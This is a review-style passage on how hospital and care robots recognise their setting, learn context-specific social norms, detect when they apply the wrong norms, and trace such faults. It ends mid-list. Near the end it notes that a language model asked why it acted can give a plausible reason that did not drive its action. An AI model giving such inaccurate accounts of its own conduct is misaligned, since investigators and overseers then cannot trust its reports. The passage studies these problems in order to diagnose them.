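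This design separates sensitivity, which is a reason not to speak in front of others, from urgency, which is a reason not to wait until they leave. A norm about visitors tends to merge the two. When a message is both sensitive and urgent, such as a warning that the patient must not take the tablet already in their hand, the robot must choose between speaking in front of others and waiting, or find another way to deliver it. In the studies, people said what they would prefer in imagined homes and offices, so their answers may not apply to a hospital, where someone's life can depend on an urgent message.

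### When nobody has settled which norms apply

Field studies suggest that people sometimes have not agreed on which norms apply in a blended setting. In the cases described so far, there was a correct set of norms, which the robot could fail to find.

Several settings hold at once in a nursing home, since the residents live where the staff work. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports on interviews and focus groups with 23 people, including residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders, about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. Participants' expectations included that nobody should discuss a resident's health in the hallway and that the robot should knock and ask before entering a room. Both are reasonable, but the robot's job makes the first one hard to follow.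 It has to stay in contact with the resident all the way to the therapy room, and even a friendly "your physiotherapy starts in five minutes" is information about the resident's health.

Norms can also differ between places that have the same label. Mutlu and Forlizzi studied a hospital delivery robot in 2008. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) summarizes their finding that staff groups saw the same robot differently depending on how much disturbance was acceptable on their wards. A robot that stored one norm set for "ward" could therefore be welcome on one ward and a nuisance on another, even if it recognized both correctly.

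Tornbjerg and Kanstrup studied mobile robots in the basement of a Danish hospital, where the robots had been pulling heavy carts for the kitchen staff since 2016. They interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work. The narrow hallways had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for heavy traffic, such as the porters' trucks. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either lane, and the staff were unsure where the robots belonged. The hospital and the manufacturer later marked separate robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots often left them to avoid people and objects.

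The same hallway was a workplace for two groups who wanted different things from the robots. The kitchen staff were supposed to benefit from the robots, while the porters got no benefit and had to slow down behind them. Some porters switched the robots off, and frustrated workers locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Eight of the 16 kitchen staff did some of the robots' work themselves because they felt the robots were unreliable.

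Norms do not explain all of this. The robots were slow, stopped whenever something came too close and sometimes broke down, which would have annoyed people in any lane. But better perception could not have resolved the confusion over lanes. A robot with perfect sensors would have recognized the hallway, the lanes and the porters, but it still would not have known which lane's norms applied to it, because the hospital had not decided.

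The robot's role is often unsettled too. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup cite earlier research in which hospital staff saw a robot as an alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner, and could change their view over time. In the interviews for *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), people treated a robot as a sign of what kind of hospital they were in, and one suggested giving it a uniform. They also wanted it to stay within clear professional boundaries. A patient who sees the robot as staff will expect it to keep medical information confidential, while one who sees it as a talking cart may not think to ask whether it does. Tornbjerg Eriksen did fieldwork at three Danish hospitals for *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (2023) and concluded that hospitals need to divide responsibility for the robots clearly among the staff. The porters and the kitchen staff would then have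 someone to take their dispute to.

Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that such gaps are to be expected. In their view, a robot can't store all the guidance it needs as a finished list of norms, because some of it depends on cues in the surroundings and on what people and robots work out as they act together. People and robots may even need to negotiate what counts as the context. This view goes further than variants, institutions and fuzzy categories, which all assume that the right description of the room exists and that the robot's task is to find it.

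In the patient's room, negotiation can simply mean letting the patient decide. If she says, "You can talk in front of my sister", she has settled what kind of occasion the visit is, and the robot may name the drug. Until then, the robot can ask, but it has to word the question carefully. "May I discuss your HIV medication in front of your visitor?" reveals the information it was meant to protect, while "I have a delivery for you. Is now a good time?" reveals very little. Even a careful question puts pressure on the patient, who may agree to something she would rather have avoided because it is awkward to send the visitor out. Asking her beforehand, when she is alone, would work better, and would also help on days when she is too ill to answer.

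Negotiation doesn't guarantee agreement. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which caregivers and medical staff considered a robot that watches an older person in the bathroom in case of a fall. The person wants privacy and asks the robot to stop filming. The medical staff were concerned about the person's dignity and wanted the robot to respect the request at once, while the caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their duty. Each group had a good case, because a bathroom is very private and a fall there can be dangerous. The researchers used these answers to design a system that analyzes the movements of the person's joints and doesn't store the camera's images. This reduces the conflict between the two norms, though it doesn't settle which should take priority.

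## How a misread setting corrupts what the robot learns

A hospital robot that briefly mistakes a patient's room for the corridor may break a norm or two, but the fault ends when it corrects its context estimate. The damage can last much longer if the robot learns norms by watching people, because it records each observation under its estimated setting. Suppose the robot has just left a patient's room but still classifies its location as the room. Two porters are joking loudly in the corridor, so the robot records that people talk loudly in patients' rooms. The next morning it identifies the room correctly, applies the norm it learned and greets the patient loudly.

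By the time the behavior appears, the robot's estimate of the context is right, and the mistake that caused the behavior may be weeks old. The robot's record for the corridor is also missing an observation that belonged there, so it learns the corridor's norms more slowly.

### From observations to a norm

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, describe a learning algorithm that makes it possible to follow such an error number by number. They attach an interval to each norm:

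N = D_C^[α, β] A

D states whether the action A is obligatory, forbidden or permissible in the context C. The two numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The lower number, α, is the belief, or the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper number, β, is the plausibility, or 1 minus the share that supports the opposite. The gap between them represents how much the robot doesn't know. An interval from 0 to 1 means complete ignorance, and one from 0.9 to 1 means strong support.

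The robot learns what is permitted in a setting as follows:

1. It starts each norm at 0 to 1.
2. It observes a source, such as a visitor, a member of staff or a sign, and records whether that source treats the action as permitted (yes, no or unknown).
3. It works out the belief and plausibility of the norm given that observation alone. For a clear yes both are 1, and for a clear no both are 0.
4. It mixes these values with the old ones:

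new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the observation

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A large p₂ makes the robot learn quickly and forget quickly.

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that every clear yes or no multiplies the width of the interval by p₁. The width therefore depends on how many observations the robot has filed and how much weight it gave them, not on whether they agree or belong in that file.

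Suppose p₂ is 0.1 and the robot has correctly filed ten observations that loud talk is not permitted in a patient's room. Its interval for "loud talk is permitted" is then 0 to 0.35. If it mistakenly files three observations of loud talk in the corridor under the patient's room, the interval becomes 0.27 to 0.53. The robot is further from the truth, yet the interval's width has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.25. It would need another 17 correct observations to bring its belief that loud talk is permitted below 0.05.

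More observation doesn't help if the mistake recurs. If the robot's context estimate lags at every doorway, the robot will record a few observations under the wrong setting on every visit. If three in every 13 observations recorded for the room come from the corridor, its estimate for the room will stay around 23% however long it keeps learning.

### Two agents on the way to a boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that move from a library into a boardroom while learning what is permitted in each. One agent always has its correct location. The other is uncertain near the threshold, where it counts each observation toward both settings, to different degrees. The observations were yes-or-no answers from an experiment with 360 people, apparently the recognition task described earlier. The table compares what the agents learned with the share of people who said the action was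 permitted.

| Action and setting | People who said yes | Certain agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking, library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking, library | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

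Everyone accepted talking in the boardroom, so the observations near its door made the unsure agent too permissive about talking in the library. Few people accepted walking around in the boardroom, so the same agent became too strict about walking in the library. If a robot treated an action as permitted whenever the interval's midpoint was above 0.5, the unsure agent would talk in the library and the certain agent would not.

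The unsure agent is also more confident than the certain one, because it counted the threshold observations toward both settings and so had more data for each. Each agent learned about four actions in both settings, which gives eight intervals. The certain agent's intervals are about 0.37 wide, and all eight contain the human figure. The unsure agent's are about 0.22 wide, and only two contain it, although two of the misses are by just 0.01. Mixing the observations did little harm for reading and listening, which people accept almost equally in both settings.

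The unsure agent made a different kind of error about drinking in the library. The agents had no data on this norm, so the certain agent's interval correctly stayed at 0 to 1. The unsure agent narrowed its interval anyway, using answers about the boardroom. A robot that asks only about norms it has no evidence on would then be less likely to ask about this one.

These results come from single runs along one route, and the paper doesn't give the values of p₁ and p₂. They show that uncertainty about the setting can produce narrow, wrong intervals, but not how often this would happen to a real robot or how large the errors would be. The boardroom runs also end before the agent can return to the library, where correct observations would gradually dilute the error. A companion paper, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and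 colleagues, 2017), provides some evidence that the order of observations matters little. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled 30 people's answers, the learned values ended up close to those from a single run, but the setting was never in doubt in that test.

Survey answers are also easier to learn from than behavior, because people in the experiment said explicitly when an action was not permitted. A robot in a real library sees only that people aren't drinking, and can't tell whether a rule forbids it or they just aren't thirsty.

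### Settings that the robot sorts for itself

The simulated agents had two clearly defined settings, but the robot in *Affecta-Context* (Frederiksen and Støy, 2024) forms its own contexts. It estimates the size of a room from how long it can drive before it has to stop, then finds the best match on a grid of 100 cells, each representing a possible context. People tell it which of two behaviors suits the room better, and it updates the ranking of behaviors in that cell. It also updates the neighboring cells, by an amount that halves with each step away.

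After 72 interactions with six people, the robot had learned to prefer lively gestures in a 6-by-5-meter living room and calmer ones in a 2-by-3-meter bedroom. What it learned also spread to neighboring cells, so it could choose a behavior in a new 4-by-4-meter room without any training there. Of 90 people who watched videos, 58 preferred its choice to a randomly selected alternative.

The same spread can also apply feedback to the wrong setting. The robot's measurements often placed it between the regions for the two training rooms, and it did not consistently match a room to the same cell. Frederiksen and Støy attribute this to relying on a single measurement. They did not test how this affected the learned preferences, but a staff break room and a patient's room of equal size would share a cell, and the robot would learn one set of manners for both.

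In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) use much richer information. Their system learns how appropriate nine robot actions are from pictures of a home and five office spaces, one setting at a time. It separates each picture into the people and the surroundings, and rehearses old examples to avoid forgetting earlier settings. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.55, compared with 0.39 for the best other method. As it learned new settings, its typical error on earlier ones grew by 0.02 points on a five-point scale with rehearsal and by 0.08 without it.

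The researchers sorted the training pictures and the rehearsal memory by the true setting, so the study doesn't show what misfiled examples would do. They may harm this network less than the robots above, because it scores actions directly from the picture instead of looking up norms under a label. However, the pictures were synthetic, and a real robot at a doorway often sees one room while hearing people in another.

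### Asking instead of watching

A robot can avoid many wrong inferences by asking what is allowed. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove the humanoid robot Pepper to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. At each place, Pepper guessed the type of place or said that it was new, and a person typed in the correct answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to, for example, talk loudly or walk around. A single answer set the range for a new norm to [0, 0] or [1, 1], which means complete certainty.

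Pepper recognized four of the five new types of place as new and identified four of the five familiar ones. Its two mistakes did not affect the norms because the person corrected each label before Pepper asked anything. Ayub and Wagner note that wrong information from the person would hurt the system's performance.

Without that correction, asking fails when the robot needs it. Pepper learned that it may talk loudly in kitchens. Suppose it then enters a hospital's quiet room, sees a sink and a kettle, and takes it for another kitchen. If it asks only in new settings, it will talk loudly without asking. If it does ask, it will record the "no" as a fact about kitchens, becoming less sure about kitchens and learning nothing about quiet rooms. Similarly, when the person said that quiet talk was not allowed in one of the two libraries but was allowed in the other, Pepper merged the answers into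 a single interval of 0 to 0.5.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on software assistants, distinguishes between errors from known uncertainty and errors the agent makes confidently. Asking questions in advance helps with known uncertainty, but a robot that is wrongly sure it is in a kitchen has no reason to ask which room it is in.

A verbal instruction can name the setting where a norm applies. The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) stores norms with the same kind of interval, and in one example it ties the norm about eating to being on a bus. If a nurse tells the robot "we whisper in patients' rooms", the robot can link the norm to the right setting even if it has mistaken the room for the corridor. But if the nurse says "we whisper here", the robot has to infer the setting and may get it wrong.

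### False norms that don't wash out

In the interval method, correct observations slowly outweigh a false norm. Language models seem to correct themselves less reliably. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden norms, which the models could learn by watching others and seeing who was penalized. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in learning the norm.

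The stronger models formed their beliefs mainly in the first 50 of 200 steps and improved little afterwards. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed norm 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. Li and colleagues kept each norm fixed and made every penalty public and immediate. A hospital robot would get less feedback, since patients rarely tell a robot which of its habits they dislike.

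A robot that follows a false norm can also produce evidence for it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can act on a wrong rule in its memory, then derive the same rule again from the record of those actions. A robot that speaks loudly at the bedside may get loud answers, which it records as further evidence that people speak loudly there. Deleting the rule would not be enough, because the records would remain and the robot could learn the rule from them again.

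A robot that files an observation correctly may still apply it in the wrong setting. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well four memory systems for personal assistants learned how users like to be helped. The system that stored its notes in files made better choices than an assistant with no memory, but it still applied preferences in contexts where they didn't hold.

### Keeping misfiled observations out

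One remedy is to give an observation less weight when the robot is unsure of its context. People appear to do something like this when they learn movements. In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (2021), Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert had people reach for targets while a robotic handle pushed their hand. The participants learned two contexts, each with its own target position and direction of push. When the researchers paired one context's target with the other's push, participants adjusted their memory of a context by an intermediate amount, in line with how probable that context was. The researchers' model also always allows for the context being new, which Pepper would need in the quiet room.

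Such weighting is not enough for norms, however. The unsure agent in the library already split its observations and still ended up with narrow, wrong intervals, because even an observation with half the weight narrows the interval. Discounting, an operation in Dempster-Shafer theory, avoids this. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) explains that discounting mixes evidence from an unreliable source with evidence that supports neither answer. If the robot is only 50% sure of the setting, a "yes" then counts as an interval of 0.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 1.

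The next table applies these options to the three corridor observations from the earlier example, assuming the robot was 50% sure it was still in the patient's room.

| Treatment of the three observations | Interval for "loud talk is permitted" | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.27 to 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Half weight | 0.14 to 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Discounted by half | 0.14 to 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Held back | 0 to 0.35 | 0.35 |

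Discounting leaves the interval wider than before, as doubtful evidence should, but it doesn't remove the error. Both methods work only if the robot recognizes that it is unsure of the setting. In the earlier example of a lagging filter, the robot was still more than 90% sure it was in the corridor at its first reading inside the room, so it would have assigned that observation almost entirely to the corridor.

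Holding observations back works better against a lag in the robot's estimate of its setting. The robot sets aside what it sees near a doorway until the estimate settles, then works out where it probably was at the time. Discarding those observations would be simpler, but the robot would then never learn norms that apply only at doorways, such as knocking.

To correct errors it discovers much later, the robot needs a longer memory. An interval doesn't record which observations moved it, so the robot can't remove one. If it keeps each observation with its time and place, it can refile them and recalculate the norm. Wang and colleagues tested a similar design for software agents, in which the agent stores raw records and derives temporary guidance from them for each task. It outperformed a memory of stored rules in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though none of the tasks involved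 social norms. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also recommends keeping raw episodes, after finding that memories a model keeps rewriting can become worse than no memory. Pepper could not have refiled anything, because it deleted its images after learning each place. A hospital might require such deletion for privacy, but the robot could then keep short notes such as "two adults, loud talk, near door 12".

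Finally, the robot can check what it has learned against local people. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent could compare its intervals with human consensus, then either correct its beliefs or look for features of the setting that it had overlooked. When opinion is divided, the robot needs to ask more than one person. Since 42% of people accepted talking in the library, a robot that asked one of them at random would have a 42% chance of hearing its false norm confirmed. Asking three people and going with the majority would lower that only to 38%. For walking, which 91% accepted, asking one person would usually be enough. The robot can also ask fewer questions by focusing mainly on actions whose norms differ between neighboring settings, since misfiled observations distort those norms most.

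## Detecting a wrong norm set and finding its cause

A robot can't discover that its active norms are wrong by checking its conduct against them. Suppose the hospital robot has entered a patient's room but still has the corridor's norms active. It plans to announce its delivery loudly, and the plan passes the check because none of the active norms forbids loud speech. The norm of quiet does forbid it, but the robot has failed to activate that norm.

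Checking compliance doesn't reveal spurious norms either. If a robot in a study room wrongly applies the washroom's ban on taking pictures, it will refuse to take one and so comply with the ban. To detect the error, the robot needs evidence from outside its active norm set, which can come from the data behind its context estimate, a separate monitor, or the people around it.

### Warning signs inside the robot

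The active norms may be wrong if the robot's context estimate shows no clearly most likely context, or if the leading context is losing probability. Checking for these signs catches many errors at doorways, though sometimes late. In the earlier filter example, the probability of "room" was between 25% and 75% only at the third and fourth readings, more than two meters past the door. The check also misses confident mistakes, such as when the robot labels a washroom a corridor with 98% certainty.

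Some confident mistakes occur because the scene doesn't fit any context the robot knows. A classifier usually compares contexts with each other, so its probabilities add up to 100% even if every context fits badly. In the earlier example of a family gathered around a patient who has just died, the robot's statistical model might give the scene a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a patient's room and 1 in a million in each of two other contexts. If the three contexts were equally likely beforehand, the classifier would give "patient's room" a probability of 98%, even though 1 in 10,000 is a poor fit. A robot that checks how well the best context fits could recognize an unfamiliar occasion, but it might also mistake new furniture for one. It would still miss a change that leaves the scene looking ordinary, such as the end of visiting hours.

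Another warning sign is a pair of active norms that are rarely active together. Malle and colleagues (2019) propose a network of norms whose links represent the probability that two norms are active in the same context. A robot could use such a network to check its active norms. Suppose its log covers 1,000 moments, with the chime norm active in 400 and the norm of quiet in 300. If the two were unrelated, both would be active in about 120 moments. If both have been active in only two, one of them is probably wrong whenever they are active together.

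This check could catch a chime norm that stayed on after the robot activated the norms for a patient's room. It would not catch a wrong label in a robot that classifies whole contexts, because the active norms would all belong to the same context and fit together. It could also give false alarms in blended settings, where unusual combinations may be correct. If the chime norm often stays on by mistake, the log will contain many cases of it alongside patient-room norms, and the check will not flag the combination.

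The robot could also run a second context detector that uses different evidence, such as its position on a floor plan, and raise an alarm when the two disagree. Suppose there are two possible contexts, each detector is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 readings, the main detector is wrong 100 times, and the second disagrees with it in 90 of those cases. The second also disagrees 90 times when the main detector is right, so half the alarms are false, and an alarm doesn't show which detector is right. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, two detectors that share a camera fail together when something blocks it.

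### Testing the setting against its norms

A robot can guess its context from a few norms. Malle and colleagues suggest that it can then test the guess by predicting which other norms should apply in that context and checking whether people follow them.

For example, the robot may consider the corridor 90% likely and a patient's room 10% likely when it notices that the people around it are whispering. If it expects whispering 60% of the time in a patient's room and 5% of the time in a corridor, Bayes' rule gives

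P(room | whispering) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

The robot now has a reason to doubt its label, although its lidar readings are the same as before.

The method can become circular. If the label "corridor" switched on the chime norm, the robot can't count the chime norm as evidence that it is in a corridor. Only norms it inferred independently, from an object or people's behavior, can test the label. People also break norms, so two porters talking loudly at a bedside would make the corridor seem more likely than it is.

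### Monitors that see only some of the actions

A separate monitor can compare a robot's actions with the monitor's own list of norms, which doesn't depend on which norms the robot has activated. But a monitor rarely observes every action. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* describes how a monitor can infer some of the actions it missed. In the paper's example, robots must not enter occupied offices, and cameras cover only some of the corridors.

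The three robots start in offices a, d and e, and each moves at every step. The monitor observes the first robot driving from a to b but misses the other two moves. One step later, it observes the robot that started in e leaving a. That robot must have driven from e to a in the first step, when a still counted as occupied, so the monitor has identified a forbidden move. The robot in d could only have gone to a or e, which were both occupied, so the monitor can infer that it broke the norm too, without knowing which office it entered. The paper calls this a "discovered" violation. A monitor that relied only on the moves it observed would have detected neither violation.

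A monitor with incomplete observations can still prove that a robot broke a prohibition, because one observed forbidden action is enough. To prove that the robot violated a prescription by omitting a required action, the monitor needs a complete record of the robot's actions in that step. Otherwise its verdict is "unknown". A hospital monitor with incomplete coverage could therefore report that a robot photographed a patient, but not that the robot failed to announce itself.

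The researchers tested the method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of violations the monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Without inference | Identified with inference | Also discovered with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

These results come from a fast, approximate method, because an exhaustive search through all possible combinations of actions takes too long in large buildings. In small random scenarios with several norms, where the monitor had a 40% chance of seeing each action, the exhaustive search detected 56% of violations, compared with 45% for the approximate method and 32% without inference.

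The method is designed never to report a violation that didn't happen, so the monitor applies a norm only when the norm is certain to be relevant. In the simulated offices, relevance depended only on where the robots were. In a hospital, it might depend on whether a patient is asleep, which is as hard for the monitor to detect as for the robot. If the monitor took the context label from the robot, it would repeat the robot's mistake, so it would need its own sources, such as door sensors or the ward's schedule.

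### How people respond when a robot breaks a norm

People can notice a broken norm without knowing anything about the robot's norm set. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how they respond. Lawrence's master's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023), describes the same experiment and adds results on behavior, skin conductance and heart rate, so the two publications count as one study.

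The researchers recruited 62 people and analyzed data from 60. Each played a scavenger hunt in a laboratory against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and believed that every object they found would earn them $2. For half of them, the robot broke a norm on each of its last four turns. It rammed boxes marked "Fragile", kept searching during the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a lab that was supposed to be quiet, and stole a cup from the participant's bin. For the other half, the robot followed the norms.

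| Average score (possible range) | Robot kept the norms | Robot broke the norms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5 to 25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6 to 30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9 to 45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Robot's competence (5 to 25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |

The people whose robot broke norms also spoke more and showed more emotion on video. Lawrence had usable physiological data from only 25 participants, partly because a faulty sensor spoiled the data from the first 20. In the group that saw violations, skin conductance, which rises with arousal, peaked significantly more often during the violations than while the same people read quietly. The other group showed no such difference during the same turns. Heart-rate variability, which tends to fall under stress, showed a similar pattern, but not a statistically significant one.

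The effect on discomfort is the most convincing. The differences in trust and enjoyment only just reach significance, and the outcome of the game may partly explain them. The robot often won when it broke the norms and usually lost when it kept them, so some participants may simply have disliked losing.

The loud noise is the closest match to a hospital robot that speaks too loudly. Two participants did not notice it, and the others' reactions ranged from amusement to bewilderment. A robot that interpreted laughter as approval would have misread some of these reactions.

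### Reading errors from faces and voices

A hospital robot can't attach sensors to every visitor's hand, so it would have to read reactions with a camera and a microphone. ERR@HRI, a series of research competitions, measures how well software can do this. The first competition, in 2024, used 89 sessions in which 23 people talked to a robotic well-being coach.

The next edition used 101 conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) report results for the organizers' baseline program on 20 test conversations. It detected 39.5% of the robots' errors, such as interrupting the user, and gave 163 false alarms, about eight per conversation. It detected 29% of users' attempts to correct the robot, with 97 false alarms. Two teams beat the baseline.

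The latest edition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), supplied webcam recordings of people watching robots and humans carry out tasks, most of which went wrong. The baseline program had to judge from the viewer's reaction whether the task had failed. Its success rate, averaged across recordings with and without a failure, was 50.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Its other scores imply that it recognized only 4 of the 43 recordings without a failure. In another task, programs had to judge from about two seconds of video whether a viewer expected things to go badly. This could give a robot time to stop before it breaks a norm, but the baseline scored only 0.564 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. Three teams beat at least one of the baselines, though the organizers don't give their scores.

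Better software may not be enough, because people often don't show that they have noticed a mistake. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people talked to a robot that made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting or sharing too much information, and pressed a button to mark each remark that seemed wrong. The best face-reading model scored 0.48 on the same scale, slightly below chance, although it reached 0.78 on a separate set of clips in which people looked openly confused. The researchers then asked 17 people to judge 20 of the conversation clips without sound. They were right 56% of the time on average, while always answering "no mistake" would have been right for 70% of the clips. The people talking to the robot may have shown their reactions less because they could already report mistakes with the button.

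In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) placed a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks, and people reacted to it more openly. The 49 participants reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but many of the same reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong.

| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
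| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The most common reactions are weak evidence of an error, and the reactions that provide stronger evidence are less frequent. Suppose a hospital robot breaks a norm on 5% of its deliveries and people react as they did in the hallway. A smile leaves the probability of an error at about 5%, while a shocked expression raises it to about 29%. These estimates are rough because one column counts errors and the other counts whole interactions.

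Reactions were also slow, beginning an average of 18.8 seconds after the error. A robot driving at 0.7 meters per second could be 13 meters away by then and link the reaction to the wrong action. To avoid this, it would need a record of what it had done over the previous minute.

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded people's faces with a camera worn around the neck. Their model detected robot errors better than standard methods did and worked especially well for people whose reactions were already in its data. It might therefore suit a ward's regular nurses better than its patients and visitors, who keep changing.

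### What a reaction leaves open

Even a clear reaction usually shows only that something is wrong. If a patient winces, the robot may have spoken too loudly, come too close or named a drug in front of a visitor, or the patient may be in pain. In the coffee study, some people treated the robot's tight grip on the cups as an error, although its designers had intended it.

In *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction*, Tian and Oviatt separate social errors, which break norms and harm people's view of a robot's social skills, from performance errors, which make the robot seem incapable of its task. They cite a video analysis by Giuliani and colleagues in which people behaved differently after norm violations than after technical failures. People's reactions might therefore help distinguish the two, but they would not identify which norm was violated. Norm violations may also be harder to detect.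 Janssens and colleagues describe an earlier detector, based on head and shoulder movements, that was less effective for norm violations than for technical failures.

Research has only partly addressed this problem. Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026) note in *REPAIR-Bench* that earlier work emphasized whether a failure had occurred. Their benchmark, built from 214 trials with 41 people, aims to go further and also covers recovery.

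People's remarks can be more specific than their facial expressions. "Shh, she's asleep" identifies both the norm and the reason for it. In the coffee study, people responded to 58% of errors with remarks that did more than signal a mistake. The figure was 96% in groups but 15% when people were alone, probably because they had nobody to explain the problem to. A robot is therefore less likely to hear a useful remark from a patient who is alone than from one with visitors.

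### Tracing one fault to its cause

Suppose a nurse reports that the robot spoke loudly in a patient's room just after two o'clock. An investigator who has the robot's log could proceed as follows:

1. Establish the true setting from other evidence, such as a door sensor and the nurse's account. If the patient had asked the robot to speak up, it may have done nothing wrong.
2. Check the volume that the robot chose. If it chose a low one, the fault is in the loudspeaker.
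3. Check whether the norm of quiet was active when the robot began to speak. If so, see whether the planner ranked another norm above it.
4. If the norm of quiet was not active, look for it among the norms that the robot had stored for patients' rooms at the time. If it isn't there, the robot had never learned it, or had lost it.
5. If the robot had stored the norm, follow the context label from the door to the moment of speech. This shows whether the label was wrong throughout, wrong for a single reading or right all along. If it was right all along, the norm's activation condition is probably at fault.
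6. Look for active norms that call for loud speech, and check when each one switched on and whether it still applied.

The last step is necessary even if an earlier step has revealed a fault, because a robot that fails to notice a new setting often has both missed and stale norms. The table shows the typical log entries for each cause. It assumes the corridor has a norm of speaking up so that people can hear the robot over the noise.

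| Cause | Context label | Norm of quiet | Norm of speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed norm | Still "corridor", or correct but without the activation that should follow | Stored but not active | Not needed, if the robot's normal voice is loud |
| Stale norm | Often still "corridor" | Active or not | On since the corridor |
| Single-frame error | "Patient's room" except for one reading just before the speech | Active before and after, but off for that reading | May switch on for that reading |
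| Norm never learned | "Patient's room" | Not stored for this setting | Not needed, if the robot's normal voice is loud |
| Norm outweighed | "Patient's room" | Active but ranked lower | Active for a valid reason, such as a patient who is hard of hearing |

A stale norm and an outweighed one can look alike, because in both cases the planner may have ranked speaking up above staying quiet. The norm to speak up is stale if it no longer applied, as when the robot activated it for the noise in the corridor. If the robot activated it because the patient is hard of hearing, both norms apply, and the only question is whether the planner ranked them correctly.

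The investigator can test a diagnosis by replaying the recorded sensor data with one change. If correcting the label makes the robot choose a low volume, the wrong label was probably the cause. If the robot still chooses a high volume, the investigator can add the norm of quiet to the active set and run the replay again.

If a language model plans the robot's actions and the robot keeps no list of active norms, the log must contain the full text that the model received, including old instructions. If the robot spoke too loudly, the investigator can run the model on this text several times with an explicit rule to be quiet and several times without it, because the model's answers may vary. If the rule reliably lowers the volume, the model had probably failed to apply the norm, though the explicit rule may also have made it give the norm more weight. Asking the model why it spoke loudly is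 less reliable, because it can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did.

### Event recorders

All of this depends on the robot keeping suitable records. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state. To diagnose norm faults, the internal data would have to include the probability of each context, when each norm switched on or off, and how the planner ranked conflicting norms. A robot that learns would also have to save earlier versions of its stored norms. Otherwise, an investigator might find the norm of quiet in the current version and not realize that the robot had learned it only after the incident.

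The recorder also has to save data often enough to catch brief errors. If the robot updates its label every second but the recorder stores it only every ten seconds, the recorder will miss nine out of ten single-frame errors. The log would then show the right label before and after the loud announcement, and the investigator might wrongly blame the activation condition.

If the hospital has the robot delete sound and video after a few days for privacy and keep only the labels and norm changes, an investigator could still see that the robot mistook the room for a corridor, but might not be able to find out why.

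## Recovering from a wrong norm set

When a visitor hushes a hospital robot that is speaking loudly at a bedside, the robot learns that something is wrong, but not what. It may have mistaken the room for the corridor, or it may have recognized the room and lack the norm of quiet. Nobody will examine its log until later, so it has to behave acceptably while it finds out. It could proceed as follows:

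1. Slow down or pause, in a place where it blocks nobody.
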